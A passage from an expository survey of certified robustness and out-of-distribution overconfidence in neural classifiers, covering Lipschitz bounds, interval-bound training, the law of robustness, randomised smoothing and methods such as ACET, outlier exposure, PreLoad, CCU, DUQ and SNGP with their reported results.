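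However, $10^{264}$ is far above the model's sensitivity on ordinary text. The bound multiplies the worst-case factors of every layer, where weight norms reach 16, but a signal would reach the bound only if it lined up with the most-stretched direction each time. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was only 160. The model also did its matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors of a few per cent, and the predictions would be meaningless if those errors grew at anything like the worst-case rate.

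So the experiment measures the accuracy lost by requiring a bound that this method can prove. It does not show that an accurate language model has to be unstable. In a smaller experiment, a small transformer with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. This suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on scale or on the task.

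In one respect, the limits made optimisation easier. The modified 145-million-parameter architecture diverged when trained without them, but trained stably with them.

There is no theoretical reason to think that a low bound alone makes transformers inexpressive. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) designed transformers with a bound of 1 with respect to the token being processed, and proved that they can approximate any single-output function with the same limits on sensitivity. Like the approximation theorem for ordinary networks, this result does not imply that training will find a good approximation.

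### The effect of the optimiser

Newhouse and colleagues also found that the choice of optimiser changed how much accuracy a given bound cost. They compared AdamW, a standard version of Adam, with Muon, which adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction. The spectral norm of a Muon update is therefore at most the learning rate $\eta$. If weight decay also shrinks the matrix by a fraction $\lambda\eta$ at each step, its norm $w$ can grow only until

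$$w = (1 - \lambda\eta)\,w + \eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the norm never exceeds 10 if it starts below that. AdamW does not control the spectral norm of its updates, so its weight decay gives no such guarantee.

In 1,600 training runs of small networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 runs of small transformers on Shakespeare, Muon reached lower losses with lower sensitivity bounds than AdamW. One pair of CIFAR-10 networks had the same clean accuracy of about 45%, but the bound was 15.2 for the network trained with Muon and 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW. The Muon-trained network kept more of its accuracy as Euclidean attacks grew stronger. Its average probability for the correct class started lower and fell more slowly.

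The two networks also differed in how training limited their weights, so the optimiser does not account for the whole difference in their bounds. An accuracy of 45% is also poor for CIFAR-10. Still, the pair shows that networks with equal accuracy can have very different bounds, and that the training method can determine which bound a network ends up with.

### Training on a bound

Certified training needs only a bound on the outputs for the allowed perturbations of each training example, whereas a global Lipschitz bound has to hold for every possible input. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value. If a layer's inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $c$, its outputs lie within $|W|\,r$ of $Wc + b$, where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute weights. The method then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval.

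This method is exact for a single linear layer, where it gives the same shift, $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, as the dot-product argument. Its bounds are loose in deeper networks because it treats the units as independent. Suppose two units both compute $\max(0, x)$ for the same $x$ between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method only guarantees that it lies between −1 and 1.

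The training loss is the cross-entropy for the worst logits the intervals allow, with the true class at its lowest value and all the others at their highest. This is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training uses a lower bound.

### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Several methods give tighter bounds than intervals by tracking how units depend on one another. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that training with these methods usually produces worse networks than training with intervals, despite the tighter bounds. They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five methods, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Their tightness score measures how much each method can certify on a fixed, normally trained network, so a higher score means tighter bounds.

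| Method | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

With a perfect optimiser, a method whose bounds are always tighter than another's could provably never do worse. The hBox method always gives tighter bounds than intervals do, yet it did worse, so gradient descent must have failed to find the best weights.

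Jovanović and colleagues blamed two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. For example, a single unit that outputs $1 + \max(0, x + w)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1 has a true minimum of 1 for every $w$ up to 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by one of two straight lines and switches between them at $w = 0$, so its lower bound drops from 1 at $w = 0$ to 0.01 at $w = 0.01$. At $w = 0.01$ the bound increases with $w$, so the gradient gives no indication that reducing $w$ slightly would raise the bound to 1.

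The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. With intervals, the bound is piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. With CROWN or DeepZ, it can be a ratio of polynomials whose degree is multiplied at every layer. For five weight layers of 100 units, the theoretical limit on the degree is 5.4 billion. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

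These properties separate intervals from the other methods but do not predict how the others rank. CROWN-IBP (R) has both defects, yet it beat DeepZ, which has only one, in all six comparisons of datasets and networks. In a more controlled test on the same MNIST network, widening the intervals by a fixed amount left 80.0% certified. Variants that widened them less, but made the bounds jump as the weights changed, certified 81.8% when the jumps were few and 57.0% when they were very frequent. Frequent jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds.

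Jovanović and colleagues tried many modifications to the existing methods, but removing one defect often introduced another. None of the modified methods performed better than intervals.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the same bounds and changed the optimisation. They replaced the loss with its average over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens small dips. On a small network for MNIST with input changes of up to 0.1, ordinary gradients gave 91.2% certified accuracy with intervals and 90.0% with CROWN's bounds. Training on an estimate of the smoothed loss gave 87.0% with intervals and 91.5% with CROWN's bounds.

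A version of smoothing that needs less computation averages the gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. With CROWN's bounds, it certified 59.3% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 on a five-layer network, compared with 56.4% for a leading interval-based method on the same network. Smoothing did not solve the problem for large perturbations. At 8/255 on a small network, smoothing with CROWN's bounds certified 22.2% of images, while plain intervals certified 25.7%. CROWN's bounds also take too much computation for the larger networks with the best results.

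This is some of the clearest evidence for a trade-off between ease of optimisation and stability. The tighter objective describes what researchers want more accurately, but gradient descent optimises it less well. A better optimisation method partly overcame the trade-off, as Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped.

### The law of robustness

A network may also be too small to fit its data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the steepness of any model that fits noisy data closely. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of inputs per example, $p$ the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the labels. If the model's average squared error on the training data is below $\sigma^2$ by at least $\tau$, then with high probability

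$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ examples at all takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a constant $L$ takes about $nd$. For the 60,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels, $nd$ is about 47 million. By this formula, a model with a hundredth as many parameters would have to be about ten times as steep.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

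- The model's output changes at a limited rate as its parameters change, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the distribution, as happens for random points on a high-dimensional sphere.
- The labels contain some noise that the inputs cannot predict.

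The proof bounds the probability that a fixed function fits random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. By isoperimetry, a function with a small $L$ rarely takes both values, so its chance of fitting all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. For a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits the data, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

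For data such as random points on a sphere, a model of the required size exists. It is a sum of smooth bumps, one around each example, and has $n(d+1)$ parameters. This is an RBF network with one unit per example. Although deep RBF networks were hard to train, this construction is the standard way to prove that a smooth fit is possible.

Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a comparison they called highly speculative. They guessed that the images really vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, and so predicted that a robust model needs between $10^6$ and $10^7$ parameters. In the experiments, robustness appeared at about $2 \times 10^5$ parameters and kept improving up to $3 \times 10^6$. The ranges overlap, but this is weak support for the law because the guess about dimension is so loose. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$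 parameters, compared with $10^8$ to $10^9$ in the robust models of the time.

The result depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption and proves a limit of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any bounded data. Without the factor $d$, the limit for MNIST is 28 times weaker. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extended the original law from squared error to common classification losses.

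The law implies that small models cannot be stable if they fit noisy labels closely, but it does not guarantee that large models are stable. It does not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. The law also complicates the 2014 trade-off between ease of optimisation and stability, because extra parameters usually make networks easier to optimise and, by this law, are necessary for a smooth fit.

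### The best certified results

When the change to each pixel is limited, the leading methods for ReLU networks combine adversarial training with interval bounds. The combined loss is not a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a separate program must verify the trained network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first trained a teacher network adversarially. They then trained a student with the same architecture to match, on attacked images, the teacher's probabilities for the clean originals, while keeping the student's intervals narrow.

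On CIFAR-10, the student reached 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255, the best so far for ReLU networks. SortNet, an architecture with a built-in Lipschitz bound of 1, reached 40.4% at 8/255.

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the teacher had 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The student had 53.7% clean accuracy and 36.7% under AutoAttack, less than one point above its certified accuracy. Nearly all of the student's measured robustness was therefore provable, but its clean accuracy was about 20 points lower than the teacher's. The best networks without certificates, which are much larger and train on far more data, reach about 75% accuracy under attack at the same limit.

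In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled networks to two billion parameters while keeping a built-in limit of 1 on their sensitivity, measured in Euclidean distance. Their optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, and the network shifts some features sideways by one position instead of using convolutions. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves every length only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign.

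| Data | Parameters | Certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic images | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks. The previous best Lipschitz network reached 14.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, so progress has been fast, but clean accuracy is still far below the 86% of an ordinary modern classifier. The smaller radius, 36/255, allows only a very small Euclidean change, about 0.65 grey levels per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

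Greater width consistently helped on a 400-class version of ImageNet, where widening a 32-layer network fourfold raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, however, a network with four times as many parameters had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 (43.3% instead of 45.9%). Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small data set. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so adding data brings diminishing returns.

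Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier without changing its architecture. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two most common answers have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the answer is stable within a Euclidean radius of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

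where $\Psi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz certificate too, because averaging over the noise limits how fast the converted probabilities can change to $1/\sigma$ per unit.

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best certified results for Euclidean perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Smoothing estimates probabilities from samples, so its certificates can be wrong, though the chance of this is typically less than 0.1%. It also needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network for each image, whereas a network with a built-in bound needs one.

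## Training for low confidence away from the data

Stability partly conflicts with low confidence away from the training data, because a stable classifier's output changes slowly, while its confidence has to fall from near-certainty to doubt as the input leaves the data. Suppose the gap between a two-class model's logits is 5 at a training image, and a Lipschitz bound guarantees that it changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. The gap is then at least 3 everywhere within 4 units of the image, so the model is more than 95% confident there, whatever the input shows. Beyond 10 units, the bound allows the model to be undecided but does not require it, since a function that gave one class 99% for every input would also be perfectly stable.

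Adversarial training and slope penalties act only near the training examples, so engineers who want a network to have low confidence far from the data have to train it on other inputs as well or change what it computes.

### A penalty on confident answers to noise

Hein and colleagues tried the first option. They shuffled the pixels of training images to make half of their noise images and drew every pixel at random to make the other half, then blurred the results and stretched their contrast. If $Z$ is such an image, the training objective is

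$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\log \max_k p_k(Z)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is the logarithm of the confidence on noise, which is lowest when every class gets the same probability. With $\lambda = 1$, half of each training batch is noise.

This penalty might lower confidence only on noise like that used in training and leave confident points nearby. A stricter version, called ACET, therefore penalises the most confident point near each noise image:

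$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\log \max_k p_k(u)\Big].$$

The inner search works as in adversarial training but starts from noise. It could change each pixel by up to 0.3 and took 40 gradient steps per noise image, so training takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

The results for CIFAR-10 networks, given as average confidence, show which kinds of input each penalty affects. "Adversarial noise" is noise that an attacker has changed by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the confidence.

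| Input | Ordinary training | Noise penalty | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The test error was 8.87% with ordinary training and with the noise penalty, and 8.44% with ACET, so neither penalty reduced accuracy. The noise penalty worked perfectly on noise but almost not at all on adversarial noise, which confirms that the inner search is needed. ACET also lowered average confidence on adversarial examples made from real CIFAR-10 images from 100% to 63.3%, although its training included no such examples.

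Neither penalty had much effect on confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show other classes. A network can therefore learn to give low confidence on noise without becoming less confident on unfamiliar objects. Hein and colleagues observed that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a similar structure to the training images.

ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the far-away theorem applies to them. ACET raised the median factor by which uniform noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The factor became too large to matter only on MNIST, where it was $3 \times 10^{15}$. When the researchers clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range, the share that got more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10,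 but was half on SVHN.

### Real images as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced noise with a large collection of real images or texts from outside the task. In this method, called outlier exposure, the network learns to give every class the same probability on an outlier $x'$. For $K$ classes, the added loss is

$$-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \log p_k(x').$$

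Real images cover cases that noise misses. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, measured how often a random CIFAR-10 image got higher confidence than a random CIFAR-100 image. The figure was 87.3% for an ordinary network, 86.9% for ACET and 95.3% for outlier exposure, which also had a slightly lower test error than the ordinary network. However, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, as did both CIFAR sets, so the CIFAR-100 images were unusually similar to the outliers. The method may do less well on images unlike any in that collection.

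Outlier exposure has the same weakness as the simple noise penalty. Meinke and Hein searched near each of 200 noise images for a point where the network was more confident than on a typical familiar image. They found one every time, on all five datasets.

### Blends of training images

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes outliers from the training images. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short code (256 numbers for small images). The method then spreads random points over the space of codes and assigns each point to one training image. It chooses the assignment by solving an optimal transport problem, which gives every image an equal share of the points at the lowest total transport cost. The solution divides the space into one region per image.

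Where two territories meet, the assignment jumps from one training image to another. Tang and colleagues kept the 10% of borders where the two images' codes point in the most different directions. They blended the two codes at random, turned the blend back into an image, and trained the network to be uncertain about it. When they blended pairs without selecting them this way, the network remained much more confident on unfamiliar images.

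For a CIFAR-10 network, average confidence fell from 84.2% to 13.2% on SVHN and from 86.0% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100. The drop on CIFAR-100 is much larger than the one the noise penalties produced. But test error rose from 5.79% to 7.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.87% to 26.43% on ImageNet, which is inconsistent with Tang and colleagues' statement that the method does not sacrifice accuracy.

The ImageNet results are weaker in other ways too. Average confidence on five unfamiliar image sets fell by 2.6 to 8.9 percentage points. On familiar images, however, it rose from 79.7% to 88.9% while accuracy fell to 73.6%, which left the network overconfident by about 15 points, compared with less than 4 for ordinary training. Tang and colleagues reported a calibration error of only 2.7%, which is inconsistent with these figures because a calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average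 confidence and accuracy.

A fairer test compares confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images by setting a threshold that 95% of familiar images pass and counting how many unfamiliar images also pass. On ImageNet, training for low confidence reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed by less than 4 percentage points on four of the unfamiliar sets and increased it slightly on the fifth. Because the trained classifier is still a ReLU network, nothing limits its confidence far from the data.

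### An extra class that wins far away

A network can also have an extra class for "none of these". With an ordinary logit for that class, the far-away theorem still applies, and the class that wins far from the data may be a real one. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues changed the formula for the extra logit in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. If $G(x)$ is the list of features in the last hidden layer, their method, PreLoad, computes

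$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, G_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0,$$

while the other logits remain weighted sums of the features. When a ReLU network's input moves outward, its features eventually grow in proportion to the distance $t$. The ordinary logits then grow at most like $t$, but the extra one grows like $t^2$, so it wins in almost every direction.

The guarantee does not specify how far from the data the extra class overtakes the real ones. If the leading real class has a logit of $10t$ and the extra class has a logit of $0.1t^2 - 5$, the extra class overtakes it only at about $t = 100$. At $t = 50$, the logits are 500 and 245, so the network is still almost certain of the real class. For networks whose features stay bounded, the paper proves only that the confidence in a real class does not approach 1.

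PreLoad's behaviour at moderate distances depends on its training, which uses 300,000 random images as examples of the extra class. Rashid and colleagues measured the share of unfamiliar inputs that passed for CIFAR-10 networks. They tested uniform noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000, then six ordinary sets of unfamiliar images, and averaged the results over the six sets.

| Method | Scaled noise | Ordinary unfamiliar images |
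|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

The squared features therefore solve the problem far from the training data but don't improve results on ordinary images, where the plain extra class did equally well. The plain extra class's 20% is an average over five training runs with a standard error of 20 points, which is what one complete failure and four complete successes would give. Outlier exposure was better calibrated than PreLoad on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. These images still belong to a real class, but a network with an extra class trained on outliers can assign them to that class instead.

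### Uncertain weights in the last layer

Kristiadi and colleagues left the trained network as it was and described the weights of its last layer by a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, instead of single values. For two classes and last-layer features $\phi$, the logit $\mu^\top\phi$ becomes approximately

$$z = \frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}}.$$

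Dividing the logit by a positive number cannot change its sign, so the predicted class stays the same and only the confidence falls. Far from the data, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so $|z|$ approaches a limit of at most $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

The confidence at this limit can still be high. If the logit at some input is 5 and its variance is 4, the confidence there is 95.8%, and it rises to 98.2% as the features grow. If the variance is 100, the limit falls to 69%, but the confidence at the original input also falls to about 69%. The method is useful only if the data constrain the weights along familiar features and leave them uncertain along others.

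The researchers chose the overall width of the distribution by checking for high confidence on held-out images and low confidence on noise. On a task with two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on noise scaled up 100 times fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%, but confidence on familiar images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

The theorem does not cover networks with more than two classes, and the measurements on those are mixed. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, a Gaussian over the last layer reduced confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100% to 99.9% for MNIST. A Gaussian over all the layers reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but left CIFAR-10 at about 61%, worse than the last-layer version. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the original network, 1.7 with an uncertain last layer and at least 100 with uncertainty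 in every layer. Fitting the last-layer distribution took 23 seconds and required no retraining.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) removed the positive limit on $|z|$ by adding infinitely many ReLU features, whose combined effect can be calculated from a formula with little computation. The variance of the logit then grows like $t^3$, rather than $t^2$ as it does with finitely many features. As a result, the ratio of the logit to its standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, and confidence falls to its minimum. The added features hardly affect predictions near the data, so they do not help with unfamiliar photographs of ordinary brightness.

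### Two densities and a classifier

Meinke and Hein's own method, called CCU, estimates how likely an input is under the training data and under a collection of outliers. Let $r$ be the ratio of the first density to the second, and $q_k$ the network's usual probability for class $k$. With equal weight on both sources, the combined model gives

$$p_k(x) = \frac{r(x)\,q_k(x) + 1/K}{r(x) + 1}.$$

If a ten-class network assigns 100% confidence to one class, the combined confidence in that class is 99.1% at $r = 100$, 55% at $r = 1$ and 10.9% at $r = 0.01$. The predicted class is the same in all three cases.

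Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest one for familiar data. Far from all the Gaussians, those for familiar data fade much faster, so $r$ goes to zero and every class's probability goes to $1/K$. The proof assumes only that the classifier's probabilities are at most 1, so it covers ReLU networks. Unlike PreLoad's guarantee, this one gives a distance beyond which confidence is low, and it can also certify low confidence throughout a ball around a given input.

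In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) gave a reason to aim for a mixture of this form. They assumed that the true class of an off-distribution input could be anything, and looked for the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss. For cross-entropy and many other losses, this prediction follows the classifier on familiar inputs and gives every class equal probability elsewhere. They acknowledged that this is too cautious when an unfamiliar object resembles a known class, as a pickup truck resembles a truck.

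Meinke and Hein searched for high-confidence noise inside balls where CCU's confidence was certified to be at most 1.1 times $1/K$. No search could succeed against CCU there, so its perfect score follows from the proof and is not further evidence. ACET had no such certificates, yet the search succeeded against it in at most 3.5% of cases on any dataset.

Test error rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 5.6% to 5.8%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 23.3% to 25.9%. The main weakness is that the densities measure distance between pixel values, adjusted for how real images vary. A photograph of an unknown object can be as close to the training images as a photograph of a familiar one, in which case the certificate does not apply.

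### RBF units that can learn

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, returned to the idea that Goodfellow and colleagues had tried in 2014, a deep network whose response fades with distance. Their network, DUQ, learns features $f(x)$ with ordinary layers and uses RBF units only at the end. The score for class $c$ is

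$$K_c = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $e_c$ is a stored point of $n$ numbers for that class, $W_c$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ sets the width. As in the shallow RBF network of 2014, all the scores can be near zero at once.

DUQ avoids the vanishing slopes that make RBF units hard to train. It trains each score separately as a yes-or-no question, so the loss for the correct class is

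$$-\log K_c = \frac{\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}.$$

The logarithm cancels the exponential, so the slope of this loss grows with distance and a badly placed example gets a strong gradient. Each stored point follows a running average of its class's features instead of learning by gradient descent, which stops it from changing abruptly. With these changes, DUQ matched the accuracy of softmax networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. This is good evidence for the 2014 hope that better training could make such models practical, though only DUQ's last layer is an RBF layer.

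The growth that makes ReLU networks confident far from the data helps DUQ give low confidence there. Along almost any ray, $f(x)$ eventually grows without limit. Unless $W_c$ cancels that growth, the features move away from every stored point and all the scores fall to zero. Low confidence is harder to achieve closer to the data, where the layers before the RBF units may give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues called this feature collapse.

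To prevent it, they penalised

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2 .$$

Gradient penalties used for stability only reduce the size of the input gradient, but this penalty also increases it when it is too small. On a two-dimensional toy problem, penalising only large gradients gave clearly worse uncertainty estimates. Van Amersfoort and colleagues called their explanation for this difference speculative, because the penalty doesn't affect changes at right angles to the gradient, and features could still collapse in those directions.

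They also described a case where sensitivity conflicts with classification. Suppose the class depends only on the sign of $x_1$, and $x_2$ normally stays within a few units of zero. An ordinary classifier learns to ignore $x_2$, so it treats the input $(1, 1000)$ as familiar. The network should flag that input if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but it is right to ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature of a distant planet. The training labels cannot be used to distinguish these cases, and forcing the network to respond to $x_2$ can make the classes harder to learn.

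The gradient penalty also makes larger models hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) tried DUQ with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and training at first failed to reach reasonable quality. The paper attributed this to the penalty and replaced it with limits on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. After careful tuning, the whole network trained, but its results varied much more between runs than those of competing methods.

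### Keeping distances through the layers

Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP, uses such limits from the start. A residual layer computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha < 1$ times the change in its input, then

$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\|x - x'\| .$$

The upper limit is the usual Lipschitz bound, and the lower one rules out feature collapse. With $\alpha = 0.1$, every distance after ten layers is between 0.35 and 2.6 times its original size.

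The last layer of SNGP is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty at an input depends on the distance to the training data, measured here between features. Computing it exactly would take too much computation, so *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) describes an approximation that trains together with the rest of the network. Prediction takes a single pass. On a toy problem, combining this layer with the limits on the weights lowered confidence far from the data, but using either alone left it high.

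The evidence that the benefit comes from preserving distances is weaker than the theory suggests. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) found that the strength of the constraint was largely unrelated to how well such networks detected unfamiliar inputs. One possible reason is that the constraints preserve Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of how different two photographs are. Among methods of this kind, only SNGP was consistently better calibrated than an ordinary softmax as inputs gradually became less familiar. But on a toy problem in *Density-Softmax* (2023), which proposes a competing method, SNGP assigned zero uncertainty to about half of the outliers.

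DDU, a simpler related method, fits one Gaussian per class to the features of a network with similar limits. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, it rejected all the scaled noise, as expected from a density that falls with distance. On ordinary unfamiliar images, its pass rate for CIFAR-10 was 38.0%, far above PreLoad's 6.0%, but DDU had not been trained on outliers. For MNIST, its pass rate was 47.7%, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary network.

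Researchers still use these methods. *probly* (2026), a software toolkit for uncertainty, includes both DUQ and DDU. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends these methods when speed is critical, but repeats the warning that their reliability depends on the architecture and training choices.

### A comparison from 2026

Tang and colleagues compared several of the methods on CIFAR-10 using the same 18-layer architecture, but left out PreLoad, uncertain last layers and distance-preserving networks. All columns after the first give average confidence, which is ideally 10% on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and adversarial noise.

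| Training | Test error | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Adversarial noise | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| Noise penalty | 8.6% | 71.6% | 80.2% | 43.0% | 69.4% |
| ACET | 6.9% | 82.2% | 82.4% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 6.8% | 55.8% | 80.9% | 91.2% | 88.9% |
| CCU, with noise as outliers | 5.9% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 10.0% | 84.2% |
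| CCU, with photographs as outliers | 5.6% | 76.5% | 81.5% | 10.0% | 98.0% |
| Blended images | 7.5% | 13.2% | 64.8% | 26.4% | 57.7% |

ACET's confidence on SVHN was 82.2% here, compared with 26.3% in Hein and colleagues' original experiment. Meinke and Hein, who started ACET's search from photographs instead of noise, also found that the method separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN slightly worse than an ordinary network did. The large drop in confidence on SVHN in 2018 therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. In all three studies, ACET had low confidence on adversarial noise, which it is directly trained to do.

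CCU shows the same difference between what a method guarantees and what it improves without a guarantee. Its confidence on adversarial noise was the lowest possible, but the version that used photographs was 98.0% confident on adversarial examples, which lie close to real images. When trained on CIFAR-100, the version that used noise had low confidence but a test error of 50.7%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary training.

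Only the blended images brought confidence on CIFAR-100 below 70%, although those photographs mostly show none of the network's ten classes.
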